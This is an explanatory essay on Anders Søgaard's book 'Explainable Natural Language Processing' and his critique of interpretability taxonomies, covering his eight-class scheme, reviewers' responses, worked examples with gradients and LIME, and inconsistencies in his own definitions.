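# Anders Søgaard's "Explainable Natural Language Processing" and his critique of interpretability taxonomies

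## What the book is, the terms it uses and how reviewers received it

*Explainable Natural Language Processing* is a 2021 book by Anders Søgaard that classifies methods for explaining how language-processing models behave. Natural language processing, or NLP, is the branch of computing that deals with human language, from translation to chatbots. Søgaard has a PhD in language technology and has been a professor of computer science at the University of Copenhagen since 2018, according to Boye's 2026 article *At turde trække på skuldrene* in the Danish weekly Weekendavisen. He is also a poet and is affiliated with the university's philosophy department.

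Morgan & Claypool published the book as volume 51 of its series Synthesis Lectures on Human Language Technologies. The book has 107 pages and thirteen chapters. The publisher says it is intended for first-year master's students and experts.

An explanation method here is a procedure that takes a trained model and one or more inputs and returns something meant to show why the model behaves as it does. Many authors call this an interpretability method, and by 2021 there were dozens of them. Chrysostomou (2022), in *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, a review in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, describes disconnected groups that used different definitions for similar problems and sometimes repeated earlier research. Søgaard describes this problem in chapter 1 of his book. Zhang (2023), in *Explainable Natural Language Processing, by Anders Søgaard*, reports his argument that without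 a well-formed classification, researchers may study questions others have already studied and reinvent existing methods. Chrysostomou notes an example in chapter 5, which shows that two methods from the same period are identical.

Søgaard gives a related reason in a workshop paper, *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which restates the book's case with formal definitions. Researchers have found several pairs of methods that look different but are mathematically equivalent. If equivalent methods always fall in the same class, anyone looking for more pairs only has to compare methods within each class.

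### The terms, with one sentence as the input

A neural language model computes which word is likely to come next in an unfinished sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet". It first splits the text into tokens, here the five words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer updates the vector at one position with information from other positions, so the vector for "cabinet" can carry information about "keys". The numbers inside the network are called activations, or intermediate representations.

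After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score *s* for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of "are" is exp(*s*_are) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over the whole vocabulary. A competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" because the subject "keys" is plural, even though the singular "cabinet" is closer to the verb. The whole computation from input to output is called a forward pass.

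A backward pass starts from a quantity at the output, such as the score for "are", and works back layer by layer using the chain rule of calculus. Developers use backward passes in training, where the gradient of the error shows how to adjust the model's weights. To explain a prediction, one leaves the weights unchanged and follows the gradient back to the input vectors. This gradient shows how small changes to this particular input would affect the prediction, which is why *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) calls the input gradient a primary source of information for many explanation methods. Some methods send back other quantities, such as relevance scores, using their own rules.

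An attribution scores each part of the input, or of the model, for how much it contributed to the output. In the example, it might give "keys" a high score and "to" a score near zero. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two common ways to get such scores. One uses the gradients just described. The other alters the input and compares the outputs, for example by replacing "keys" with "key", running the model again and measuring how far the probability of "are" falls. Altering the input is slower because every altered version needs its own forward pass. LIME, a widely used method of this kind, runs the model on many altered versions of the input, fits a simple model to the outputs and takes the scores from that simple model.

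A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text from a model's activations. To build one for grammatical number, a researcher would run many phrases like "The keys to the cabinet" through the model, record the activations at the last word, label each phrase's subject as singular or plural, and train the classifier to predict the label. If it succeeds on new phrases, the activations contain information about number, but the model may not use that information to choose "are" as the next word. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2025) therefore count both probing and attribution among the techniques that may yield only correlations, in *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models*.

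Faithfulness usually means how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Suppose a heatmap highlights "keys", but the model predicted "are" because plural verbs were common after "the cabinet" in its training text. The heatmap would look right to any English speaker but be unfaithful. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) warns that false but convincing explanations lead people to trust a model without good grounds. Søgaard's 2022 paper uses the word only for methods that fit new parameters to a model's behaviour. The smaller the error left after fitting, the more faithful the method, and a fully faithful method has an error of zero.

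### The order of the book

In chapter 1, Søgaard reviews ten earlier taxonomies and finds most of them incomplete, inconsistent or redundant. Chapter 2 introduces the main kinds of NLP model, from linear classifiers to transformers, and then his own framework. He classifies methods by whether they need a representative sample of data and whether they work by forward or backward passes. He further divides forward methods by which of the model's representations they use. This gives eight classes, and chapters 3 to 10 cover one each.

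Each of these eight chapters briefly surveys methods, from simple to more complicated. Chapter 3, for example, begins with plain gradients and ends with DeepLIFT, a method that compares an input with a neutral reference input. Zhang counts 32 kinds of method across the chapters, including six in chapter 3, five in chapter 8 and two in chapter 6. Søgaard poses open problems after many of the methods, and Chrysostomou singles these out for praise.

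Chapter 11 turns to evaluation. Søgaard first sorts explanations by the form they take, following earlier work by DeYoung and colleagues, and arrives at four forms. For "The keys to the cabinet" they might look like this:

| Form of explanation | Example for the prediction "are" |
|---|---|
| Extractive rationale: a part of the input | The word "keys", highlighted |
| Abstractive rationale: a concept, a structure or readable text | "The subject is plural" |
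| Training instances | A training sentence such as "The doors to the garage are locked" |
| Model visualisation | A plot of how strongly the last position draws on each earlier word |

In chapter 1, Søgaard complains that earlier taxonomies sorted methods by the form of their explanations, a mistake that Zhang's review reports as the "method-form fallacy". One method can present its results in several forms. As Søgaard points out in the 2022 paper, LIME's output can appear as coefficients, rules or a picture, while the procedure behind it stays the same. Form matters more when someone wants to check an explanation, because a check that suits a highlighted word may make no sense for a training sentence.

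The chapter then divides the checks into heuristics, human annotations and human experiments, revising a scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim. A heuristic needs no human judge. For example, one might delete the highlighted word and measure how much the prediction changes. Annotation compares the explanation with what people marked as important. In an experiment, people use the explanation for a task, such as guessing the model's next output, and the researcher measures whether it helped. The three can disagree. The unfaithful heatmap above would score well against human annotations, since people would also mark "keys", but a deletion test might show that it is unfaithful. Chrysostomou reports that Søgaard sets out limitations and open problems for each kind of evaluation.

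Chapter 12 draws eleven general "Observations" from the taxonomy. Yatsko (2024), reviewing the book for the mailing list LINGUIST List, quotes one of them: "Local methods can be applied globally, whereas global methods cannot be applied locally". Søgaard calls a method local if it can explain a single input by itself, and global if it relies on a representative sample. One can run a local method over a thousand sentences and average the results, but one cannot run a method that needs those thousand sentences on just one.

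Yatsko calls the observations axiomatic, and Zhang reads them as principles for finding or designing new methods. Søgaard is more cautious in the 2022 paper, which contains six such observations. He derives some from his definitions but describes two as empirical. One is that local methods using backward passes always produce attributions. He thinks this is a natural result of how such methods work but not a necessary one, so a new method could in principle be an exception.

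The same chapter deals with what the taxonomy leaves out. Chrysostomou mentions contrastive explanations, which answer questions like "why 'are' rather than 'is'?". By the time of the 2022 paper, Søgaard had classed contrastive methods as local. The chapter closes with the ethics of explanation, where Søgaard disputes an assumption behind many demands on AI systems, that human decision making is fully transparent. A person's account of a decision can also be incomplete or wrong. Chrysostomou found this the most interesting part of the chapter because it puts in perspective what researchers expect of explainable NLP. The argument weakens the case for holding models to a standard that people fail to meet, but it gives no reason to accept unfaithful explanations from models or people. Chapter 13 lists code, datasets and benchmarks.

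### Reviews and later use

All three reviewers recommend the book. Chrysostomou calls Søgaard's view of how to define and categorise explanations "convincing" and thinks the book is accessible to a large audience with basic knowledge of NLP and machine learning. But Zhang thinks the book probably suits more experienced readers, despite its stated aim, because the style is so brief and the coverage so broad. This seems fair, since it covers 32 kinds of method in 107 pages, many of them mathematical.

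Zhang considers the review of the ten taxonomies one of the book's most important contributions. He also likes that the framework includes work few people had thought of as explanation. Chapter 4, for example, covers pruning (removing weights from a network) on the assumption that a sparser model is easier to understand.

Yatsko praises the book's logical structure but dislikes its bibliography, which lists works in order of appearance, and objects that Søgaard never defines explainable NLP. The missing definition matters because Søgaard faults other taxonomies for being incomplete, and nobody can judge whether a classification is complete without knowing what it is supposed to cover. For example, a reader who regards pruning as a way of making models smaller will not count its absence from an earlier taxonomy as a gap. Yatsko proposes defining the field as a branch of computational linguistics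 that interprets "black box techniques" to give users feedback, but this is too loose to settle such a case. The 2022 paper partly meets the objection by formally defining an interpretability method as a function that takes a model and a sample of texts and is built from three types of component, but it does not define the field.

None of the reviewers tests the scheme by trying to classify a difficult method. The book itself contains a possible test case, "influential examples", which are methods that explain an output by pointing to the training examples that contributed most to it. They appear among the global methods in chapter 8 and again among the local ones in chapter 9, so Zhang's total of 32 includes them twice. All three reviewers mention both entries, but none asks how they differ. Zhang bases his judgment that the taxonomy is "clear-cut, consistent and inclusive" on the placements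 Søgaard chose.

The clearest later use of the scheme is Søgaard's own, in the 2022 paper. Later surveys still sort methods in other ways. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) uses the common definition of local and global, which depends on whether an explanation concerns one prediction or the model's overall process, whereas Søgaard's depends on whether the method needs a sample. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) presents what it calls a novel taxonomy, based on the type of transformer a method applies to. In their survey of multilingual models, Resck and colleagues, one of whom works at Søgaard's university, divide the field by technique. Their list includes probing, attention analysis, natural language explanations and visual explanations. It therefore combines procedures, parts of the model and forms of output, the kind of mixture Søgaard had objected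 to four years earlier. These surveys show that his eight classes have not become the field's shared vocabulary, but not that his argument is wrong. The survey of multilingual models, for example, may have good reasons to use headings its readers already know.

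## How to test a taxonomy, and why Søgaard rejected ten of them

A taxonomy sorts methods along one or more dimensions, each with its own set of classes. Local/global, for example, is one dimension with two classes. In the 2022 paper, Søgaard makes three complaints about the ten earlier taxonomies. Each corresponds to a test that anyone with a list of known methods can run:

1. Does every method have a class on every dimension? If not, the taxonomy is incomplete.
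2. Does any method belong to two classes that should exclude each other? If so, the taxonomy is inconsistent.
3. Does a method's class on one dimension already settle its class on another? If so, one of the dimensions is redundant.

A dimension should be a function that assigns every method exactly one class. A taxonomy is incomplete if a dimension assigns no class to some method, and inconsistent if it assigns more than one. Dimension B is redundant given dimension A if there is a function *f* such that B(*m*) = *f*(A(*m*)) for every method *m*, because B then adds no information to A.

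Søgaard follows most of his criticisms with a "challenge". He names a method that the taxonomy should be able to classify but cannot, or asks for a method that fits an apparently empty combination of classes. This makes the criticism easy to check, since a defender only has to name the class the method belongs to or a method that fits the combination.

### Three taxonomies in detail

In 2018 Guidotti and colleagues distinguished "outcome explanation", which explains a single prediction, from "model explanation", which explains the model's overall logic. This is the local/global division under other names. They also distinguished transparent design, which produces models that people can interpret directly, from black-box inspection, which examines a finished model. This is close to the common division between intrinsic methods, where the model produces its own explanations, and post-hoc methods,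 applied afterwards. Søgaard objects that Guidotti and colleagues treat all four categories as alternatives. For example, input gradients for "The keys to the cabinet" are outcome explanation because they explain one prediction, but they are also black-box inspection because a researcher gets them by examining a finished model.

A later survey, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), describes the same scheme as nested. It separates explanation by design from black-box explanation, then divides the latter into model explanation, outcome explanation and inspection. Gradients do fit this nested scheme, as post-hoc outcome explanations. But they could also count as inspection, because the survey defines inspection as seeking a visual representation of how the model works, and researchers often show gradients as heatmaps.

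Carvalho and colleagues (2019) used four dimensions: local/global, intrinsic/post-hoc, the form of the results, and whether an explanation is "pre-model", "in-model" or "post-model". The last dimension largely repeats the second, because in-model methods are the intrinsic ones and post-model methods are the post-hoc ones. Pre-model methods analyse data without a model, so they cannot be local or global, or intrinsic or post-hoc.

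The extra dimension adds little. Leaving aside the form of the results, the scheme has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Four of them give a pre-model analysis labels that cannot apply to it, and another four are contradictory, such as a method that is both intrinsic and post-model. The remaining four are the same ones that local/global and intrinsic/post-hoc already produce.

Atanasova and colleagues (2020) sorted methods into three classes: gradient-based, perturbation-based (methods that alter the input) and simplification-based (methods that fit a simpler model). Attention roll-out belongs to none of them, because it doesn't use gradients, alter the input or fit a simpler model. It multiplies a transformer's attention weights, which set how strongly one position draws on another, through the layers to estimate how much each input word feeds into a later position. The classes also overlap,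 since LIME both alters the input and fits a simple model.

### The ten taxonomies and their faults

The other seven include *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020), the first survey of its field, which classified 50 papers. Two others, *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), cover machine learning more widely. Søgaard objects to all ten, often on several counts. The table gives his main objection to each.

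| Taxonomy | How it sorts methods | Main fault, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues, 2018 | Outcome or model explanation, transparent design, black-box inspection; the user's time and expertise | Inconsistent: local and post-hoc are rival classes |
| Adadi and Berrada, 2018 | Local/global; intrinsic/post-hoc; model-agnostic/model-specific | Inconsistent over time: a method may work on all of today's models but not on tomorrow's |
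| Carvalho and colleagues, 2019 | Local/global; intrinsic/post-hoc; pre-, in- or post-model; results | Redundant: in-model and post-model repeat intrinsic/post-hoc |
| Molnar, 2019 | Local/global; intrinsic/post-hoc; model-agnostic/model-specific; results | Redundant: every model-agnostic method is post-hoc |
| *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* | Local/global; passive/active; type of explanation | Inconsistent: the types mix a part of the model with forms of explanation |
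| Danilevsky and colleagues | Local/global; self-explaining/post-hoc | Incomplete: it leaves out many global methods |
| Das and colleagues, 2020 | Local/global; gradient/perturbation; intrinsic/post-hoc | Incomplete: some methods use neither gradients nor perturbations |
| Atanasova and colleagues, 2020 | Gradient, perturbation, simplification | Incomplete: attention roll-out has no class |
| Kotonya and Toni, 2020 | Attention, rule discovery, summarisation | Inconsistent: it mixes a part of the model with forms of explanation |
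| *Interpretable Machine Learning* | Local/global; training examples, approximation, attribution, counterfactuals | Inconsistent: LIME is both approximation and attribution |

Some of these faults are easy to repair. Søgaard points out that an intrinsic method cannot be model-agnostic, meaning able to work on any type of model, because someone has to build it into a particular model. This overlap only causes trouble if a taxonomy crosses the two dimensions. *Methods Overview*, a chapter in the current edition of Molnar's book, avoids it by dividing only post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific. But the chapter then divides only the model-agnostic methods into local and global, so gradients, which are model-specific, get no label for scope.

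Empty combinations are not always faults either. An intrinsic post-model method is impossible by definition, but an intrinsic gradient-based method may be one that nobody has built or that the survey by Das and colleagues missed. Søgaard challenges them to name one, but concedes that such methods might exist. He also opens the paper by praising taxonomies for drawing attention to options nobody has considered, which empty combinations can help them do.

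### The method-form fallacy

Several of the inconsistencies come from the method-form fallacy, the mistake of sorting methods by what their explanations look like. Molnar's results dimension, for example, puts LIME in two classes. LIME returns the coefficients of a simple linear model, which count both as an interpretable model and as summary statistics about the input features.

Other taxonomies mix forms of explanation with parts of the model. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* lists examples, attribution, rules and "hidden semantics", meaning what the units inside a network represent. A researcher can use hidden semantics to derive an attribution, so the two are not alternatives. Kotonya and Toni's taxonomy has the same problem, because a method that derives rules from attention weights belongs under both attention and rule discovery.

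Danilevsky and colleagues had already separated the technique that produces an explanation from the way it is presented in 2020. They recorded the two in different columns and noted that one can show the same attention scores as raw numbers or as a heatmap. In practice the columns were closely linked, since every paper that scored features also displayed the scores as highlighting.

The form of an explanation matters to the people who receive it. Vilone and Longo (2021) made form central to their taxonomy in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, which distinguishes numerical, textual, visual, rule-based and mixed outputs. According to Speith's (2022) *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Vilone and Longo think numbers suit experts better than laypeople. Søgaard has good reason to object when a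 taxonomy mixes forms and procedures in one list, but a taxonomy could still have a separate dimension for form, as long as it allowed several entries for a method like LIME.

### The case against intrinsic and post-hoc

Seven of the ten taxonomies use some version of the intrinsic/post-hoc division. Søgaard thinks it is unsound, partly because "post-hoc" means different things for local and global methods. A local post-hoc method, such as input gradients, comes after the model has made its prediction. A global one, such as a probe, comes after the model has been trained and adds its own training phase. A taxonomy that combines this division with the local/global one therefore uses "post-hoc" for two different properties.

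An author can avoid this by choosing one meaning and keeping to it. In *Methods Overview*, "post-hoc" means after training, which covers both gradients and probes. Danilevsky and colleagues use it for methods that need an additional operation after the prediction. The choice affects how to classify attention weights, which the model computes during the forward pass. Danilevsky and colleagues count attention as self-explaining, whereas *Towards Transparent AI* lists BertViz, a tool for viewing attention weights, as post-hoc. Søgaard's complaint therefore applies more strongly to the field's shared vocabulary than to a single careful taxonomy.

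Even a clear definition can be hard to apply. Gradients need a backward pass after the prediction, so Danilevsky and colleagues should treat them as post-hoc, but their main table lists gradients under both "post-hoc" and "self-explaining". They labelled whole papers rather than methods, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

Søgaard also argues that the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods is a matter of degree. Researchers usually train a probe on a finished model. If they trained it together with the model during the last pass through the training data, it would be unclear whether the probe was intrinsic or post-hoc. He gives TracIn as an existing example. quanda's *What is Training Data Attribution?*, part of the documentation for a software toolkit, describes such methods as tracking how much each training example reduced the model's error during training. TracIn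 does this with copies of the model saved at several stages, so it needs a record of training as well as the finished model. These cases show that some methods are hard to classify, which is true of many useful distinctions. Few people would hesitate to call a small decision tree intrinsic, because it is readable as it stands, or to call LIME post-hoc.

### Do surveys classify the same method differently?

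Søgaard also compared how different surveys had labelled the same methods as local or global and intrinsic or post-hoc. Only six methods appeared in more than one survey, and four of them received conflicting labels:

- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which sends relevance scores back from the output to the input
- LIME
- influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affected a prediction
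- TCAV, which tests how much a concept chosen by a person, such as "striped", matters to a model's output

The surveys agreed on DeepLIFT and on Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to make heatmaps for images.

Four conflicts among six methods is weak evidence about how often surveys disagree. The six are famous methods rather than a random sample, and even with a random sample of six, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. The conflicts also differ in size. LIME, for example, counts as a conflict because Das and colleagues called it both local and global, while most others called it local.

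Speith adds evidence from eleven papers, nearly all of which are not among Søgaard's ten. McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and integrated gradients as gradient-based, whereas Samek and Müller swap the labels. Integrated gradients uses a neutral reference input, as DeepLIFT does, and adds up gradients at points between that reference and the real input. It therefore uses both altered inputs and gradients, so each label describes part of the method.

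Other disagreements are only about wording. One paper puts LIME under "surrogate models" and another puts it under "explanation by simplification", but Speith regards these as two names for the same class. A method's name can also cover several procedures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that LRP and DeepLIFT come in variants, so their classification depends on which variant an author treats as standard.

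### Errors in the critique

Søgaard makes mistakes of his own. He argues that explanations by training examples are "necessarily local", and challenges *Interpretable Machine Learning* to give an example of a global one. But his list of global methods in the same paper includes two such methods, TracIn and representer points. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* shows how to write a network's score for one test input as a weighted sum over training examples. Examples with positive weights pushed the score up, and those with negative weights pushed it down.

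The contradiction seems to come from two definitions of "local". Representer points explain one prediction, so they are local in the ordinary sense. They also need the training set, which makes them global in Søgaard's sense. He apparently returned to the ordinary meaning when he wrote "necessarily local". The paper lists influence functions as local, so the same two definitions may explain why the book has influential examples in both a global and a local chapter. The mistake invalidates his charge of redundancy against *Interpretable Machine Learning*, but LIME still fits two of its classes.

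He also misreports Danilevsky and colleagues. He says they classify most attribution methods as global, but their table puts 27 of the 29 papers on feature importance in the local classes. His charge that their taxonomy is incomplete is weak too, because it has classes for global methods. Of the 50 papers they survey, 46 are local because, as they say, explanations of a model's general behaviour are outside the survey's scope.

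### When overlap is acceptable

Whether overlap between classes is a fault depends on what the taxonomy is for. Søgaard wants to narrow the search for methods that are equivalent without anyone having noticed, so he needs each method to belong to a single class. Someone choosing a tool for a hospital may want to know how it works, whether it explains single predictions and what a doctor will see, and a single label can't cover all three.

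Speith starts from needs like these. He agrees that it is misleading to list "local" and "visual" as alternatives, since LIME can be both, but he thinks authors should acknowledge overlaps rather than try to eliminate them. In his view, developers of new methods benefit most from a taxonomy of how methods work, while people choosing a method benefit from one organised by results. He makes three proposals:

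- a combined taxonomy with separate dimensions for when an explanation arises, which models the method works on, its scope, how it functions, what it produces and its output format, several of which allow more than one answer
- a searchable database of methods classified in this way
- a decision tree that leads a user to a suitable method through a series of questions

The combined taxonomy would fail Søgaard's consistency test if its classes had to be mutually exclusive, but Speith acknowledges that many are not. However, giving a method multiple labels makes it harder to notice when two authors disagree about it. The database would help by letting others check the classifications.

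Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) took merging further in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, combining the terms and dimensions of more than 50 surveys and illustrating them with more than 50 methods. They keep the local/global division but show how one kind of explanation can lead to the other. The 2021 version of their survey gives the example of SpRAy, which groups heatmaps for many individual inputs to find patterns in the model's overall behaviour. This breadth suits a reader comparing tools, but a large merged scheme also keeps the ambiguities of its sources unless its authors redefine the terms.

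*Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) takes an approach closer to Søgaard's. It criticises existing taxonomies for relying on "subjective preferences" and builds its own from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them. Like Søgaard's replacement scheme, its taxonomy separates forward from backward methods.

Surveys published in 2025 kept most of the divisions Søgaard criticised. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites Speith on misleading terminology, then sorts methods by post-hoc, local/global and model-specific/model-agnostic. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) uses passive/active, another name for post-hoc/intrinsic, and also sorts methods by how their explanations appear to users. Safety researchers also use the old terms, for example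 in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024).

*Towards Transparent AI* replaces "intrinsic" with "prompt-time", which covers explanations that a language model writes as part of its answer, such as step-by-step reasoning. Its overview marks 20 of 24 methods as post-hoc. It also labels one kind of probing local, another global and a third both, although every probe would be global under Søgaard's definition because it has to learn from a sample of data.

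## How to place a method in Søgaard's eight classes

Three questions are enough to place a method in Søgaard's own taxonomy:

1. Does the method need a representative sample of data? If it does, it is global. If it can explain a single input without one, it is local.
2. Does it use backward passes? If it does, it is backward. Otherwise it is forward.
3. If it is forward, does it read intermediate representations, continuous output or discrete output?

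A representative sample is one drawn at random from the kind of text the model handles. Using several inputs does not by itself make a method global. In the 2022 paper, for example, Søgaard counts challenge datasets as local because their sentences do not have to be typical. These datasets are sets of test sentences written to be difficult, such as fifty variations on "The keys to the cabinet".

Danilevsky and colleagues require a global explanation to be independent of any particular input. Søgaard objects that some methods learn from a whole sample but give a different answer for each input, so it is unclear in what sense they meet this condition.

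In the third question, intermediate representations include attention weights. Continuous output is a vector the model produces for a word or text, which another program can use to find synonyms or similar documents. Discrete output is the label or word the model predicts.

Søgaard does not divide backward methods in this way. Local methods therefore have one backward class and three forward classes, and so do global methods, for a total of eight. The reviews by Zhang and Chrysostomou list the methods in each class.

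| Chapter | Class | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Local, backward | Input gradients; layer-wise relevance propagation |
| 4 | Global, backward | Lottery tickets (prune a network, then retrain what is left) |
| 5 | Local, forward, intermediate | Attention weights; attention roll-out |
| 6 | Global, forward, intermediate | Attention-head pruning |
| 7 | Local, forward, continuous output | Word analogies (is "king" − "man" + "woman" close to "queen"?) |
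| 8 | Global, forward, continuous output | Probes; clustering of output vectors |
| 9 | Local, forward, discrete output | LIME; challenge datasets |
| 10 | Global, forward, discrete output | Uptraining (train a simple model to copy a complex one) |

A probe for grammatical number is global because training it requires many labelled phrases. It is forward because the model processes those phrases using only forward passes. Training the probe may involve gradients, but they pass through the probe, not the model.

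The third question is harder to answer. The book covers probes under continuous output, which suits a probe that reads a model's final vectors. But in the 2022 paper Søgaard describes a probe as reading the representation at some layer, which need not be the last. A probe on a middle layer reads an intermediate representation, so it should go in the same class as attention-head pruning.

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own attention weights. In attention-head pruning, a researcher removes some heads and measures how much worse the model performs on a representative sample of text. If performance barely changes, the model did not need those heads. The method is global because it uses a representative sample, and forward because it compares forward passes. It concerns intermediate representations because it acts on the attention weights. However,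 Yatsko notes that some pruning methods use gradients to choose what to remove. A version that ranks heads by their gradients also uses backward passes.

### A worked example: "not good"

Suppose a toy model gives a text the sentiment score

*f* = 2*g* − 3*ng*,

where *g* is 1 if the text contains "good" and 0 if it does not, and *n* does the same for "not". "Good" alone scores 2, but "not good" scores −1.

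Computing the gradients requires treating *g* and *n* as continuous variables. The gradient is 2 − 3*n* for "good" and −3*g* for "not". In the text "not good", *g* and *n* are both 1, so the gradients are −1 and −3. This calculation needs only one input and a backward pass, so the method is local-backward.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. For a text, LIME creates altered versions by deleting words at random, then fits a linear model, giving more weight to the versions closer to the original. A simplified version for the toy model can use all four combinations of the two words and weight them equally. The best linear fit is then 0.75 + 0.5*g* − 1.5*n*.

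| Words present | Score *f* | Linear fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "good" | 2 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| "not" | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| "not" and "good" | −1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The mean squared error is 0.75² = 0.5625. This method is also local, because it makes all the altered versions from one text, but it is forward, because it uses only the model's outputs. Søgaard puts LIME under discrete output. LIME usually fits the probability of a label rather than the label itself, so "discrete output" has to include scores for discrete labels.

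The gradient for "good" is −1, but the linear fit gives it +0.5. Both calculations are correct. Adding "good" raises the score by 2 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 1 when "not" is present. The gradient describes only the second case, while the linear fit averages the two: (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

Changing the weights can remove the disagreement about the sign. Suppose the original text has a weight of 1, each version with one word missing has 1/4, and the empty text has 1/16. The fit then gives −0.4 for "good" and −2.4 for "not". Deleting one word at a time gives −1 and −3, the same as the gradients, although deletion is a forward method. The disagreement therefore comes from which altered texts the fit covers and how much weight each one gets, and Søgaard's dimensions include neither.

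Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that this happens more generally. They proved that eight popular methods, including LIME and plain gradients, all approximate the model with a linear function near the input. The methods differ in what counts as "near" and in how they measure the approximation's error. Han and colleagues also proved that an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must be inaccurate in another, unless the model is as simple as the explanation.

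### Two sets of definitions

Søgaard defines his dimensions differently in the book and in the 2022 paper. The book's definitions below come from Zhang's review, which quotes them.

| | 2021 book | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Explanations rely on a representative sample | The method contains at least one inductive function |
| Backward | The method relies solely on quantities from backward passes | The method contains any backward function |

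An inductive function fits new parameters by minimising an error over a model and some data. A backward function sends gradients, relevance scores or similar quantities back through the model. A method with neither is local and forward under the paper's definitions.

Methods that mix forward and backward passes can be classified differently under the two definitions of "backward". One example is concept activation, the approach behind TCAV. It first runs examples of a concept, such as striped objects, through the model and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations from those of other examples. It then uses gradients to measure how much the model's output changes as the activations move towards "striped". Concept activation is forward under the book's definition because it does not rely solely on backward passes, and Søgaard covers it in chapter 8. Under the paper's definition it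 is backward because it contains a backward function. The paper's main table lists it as backward, but a footnote lists it as forward.

The book's definition also leaves out methods that require neither a forward nor a backward pass, such as pruning a network by deleting its smallest weights. The paper does classify these, because it counts every method without a backward function as forward.

### LIME and influence functions

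The two definitions of "global" classify LIME differently. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs of the model it explains, and Søgaard gives linear approximation as an example of an inductive function, so the paper's definition makes LIME global. Yet in the same paper Søgaard lists LIME as local and says that his definition makes this clear. The book's definition does make LIME local, because LIME needs only altered versions of one input, not a representative sample. Counting only functions fitted to a representative sample would repair the paper's definition, but it would also bring back the book's criterion.

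Influence functions are harder to place. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use them to estimate how a model's error on a test input *t* would change if a training example *z* counted slightly more. The formula is

influence(*z*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

*L* is the model's error on an example, and ∇*L* is its gradient with respect to the model's weights. *H* is the matrix of the error's second derivatives with respect to the weights, averaged over the training set. −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) estimates how the weights would shift if *z* counted more in training, and ∇*L*(*t*) converts that shift into a change in the error on *t*.

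Søgaard lists influence functions as local and forward. A footnote groups them with LIME among methods that approximate the model's output distribution. But influence functions estimate a change in error, and they do so using only first and second derivatives, so they are backward under both definitions.

Influence functions are global by the book's definition, because computing a score requires a representative sample of the training set to estimate *H*. A better argument for calling them local is that each score concerns an individual test input, as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) points out in applying them to language models. But the computation still depends on the wider training set. In one test with 55,000 training images, Koh and Liang found that a single run of 5,000 random draws was enough to identify the most influential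 examples, and that many draws is still a representative sample.

Under the paper's definition, whether influence functions are local or global depends on the algorithm used to compute them. Koh and Liang describe one that finds *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*t*) by solving a minimisation problem, which counts as an inductive function. Another approximates it by summing a series, with no minimisation. The first would make influence functions global and the second local, although both estimate the same quantity.

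Correlation of representations is a further test. It compares how two models arrange the same texts. A researcher measures the distance between every pair of texts in each model's vectors and checks whether the two sets of distances correlate. The method needs a sample of texts but fits no parameters.

| Method | Søgaard's 2022 table | By the book's definitions | By the paper's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
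| LIME | Local, forward | Local, forward | Global, forward |
| Correlation of representations | Global, forward | Global, forward | Local, forward |
| Concept activation | Global, backward | Global, forward | Global, backward |
| Influence functions | Local, forward | Global, backward | Backward; scope depends on the algorithm |

The book's definition of "global" fits Søgaard's table better, since it classifies LIME and correlation of representations correctly. The paper's definition of "backward" fits concept activation better. Combining these two definitions gives one consistent rule, but it moves influence functions to the global-backward class.

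The combined rule would also reclassify some pruning methods. According to Yatsko, the book counts all pruning as global because it changes the model's parameters. This is a third criterion, separate from needing a sample or fitting parameters. Deleting the smallest weights changes the model but needs no data, so the combined rule would class it as local.

### Can methods in different classes be equivalent?

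In Observation 3.5 of the 2022 paper, Søgaard says that no two methods in different classes can be equivalent. The classes here are the four combinations of local/global and forward/backward, since the paper's table does not divide forward methods further. He argues that the definitions exclude each other, because a method cannot both contain a backward function and lack one.

This observation is true if equivalent methods must have the same kinds of component, but then it only restates the definitions. Someone looking for duplicated research would want to know whether two methods always give the same output, and the observation is false if that is what "equivalent" means.

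Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same explanation on average, although they belong to different classes. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of an input, so it is local-backward. C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs, fits a linear model to the outputs for the same kind of noisy copies, so it is forward.

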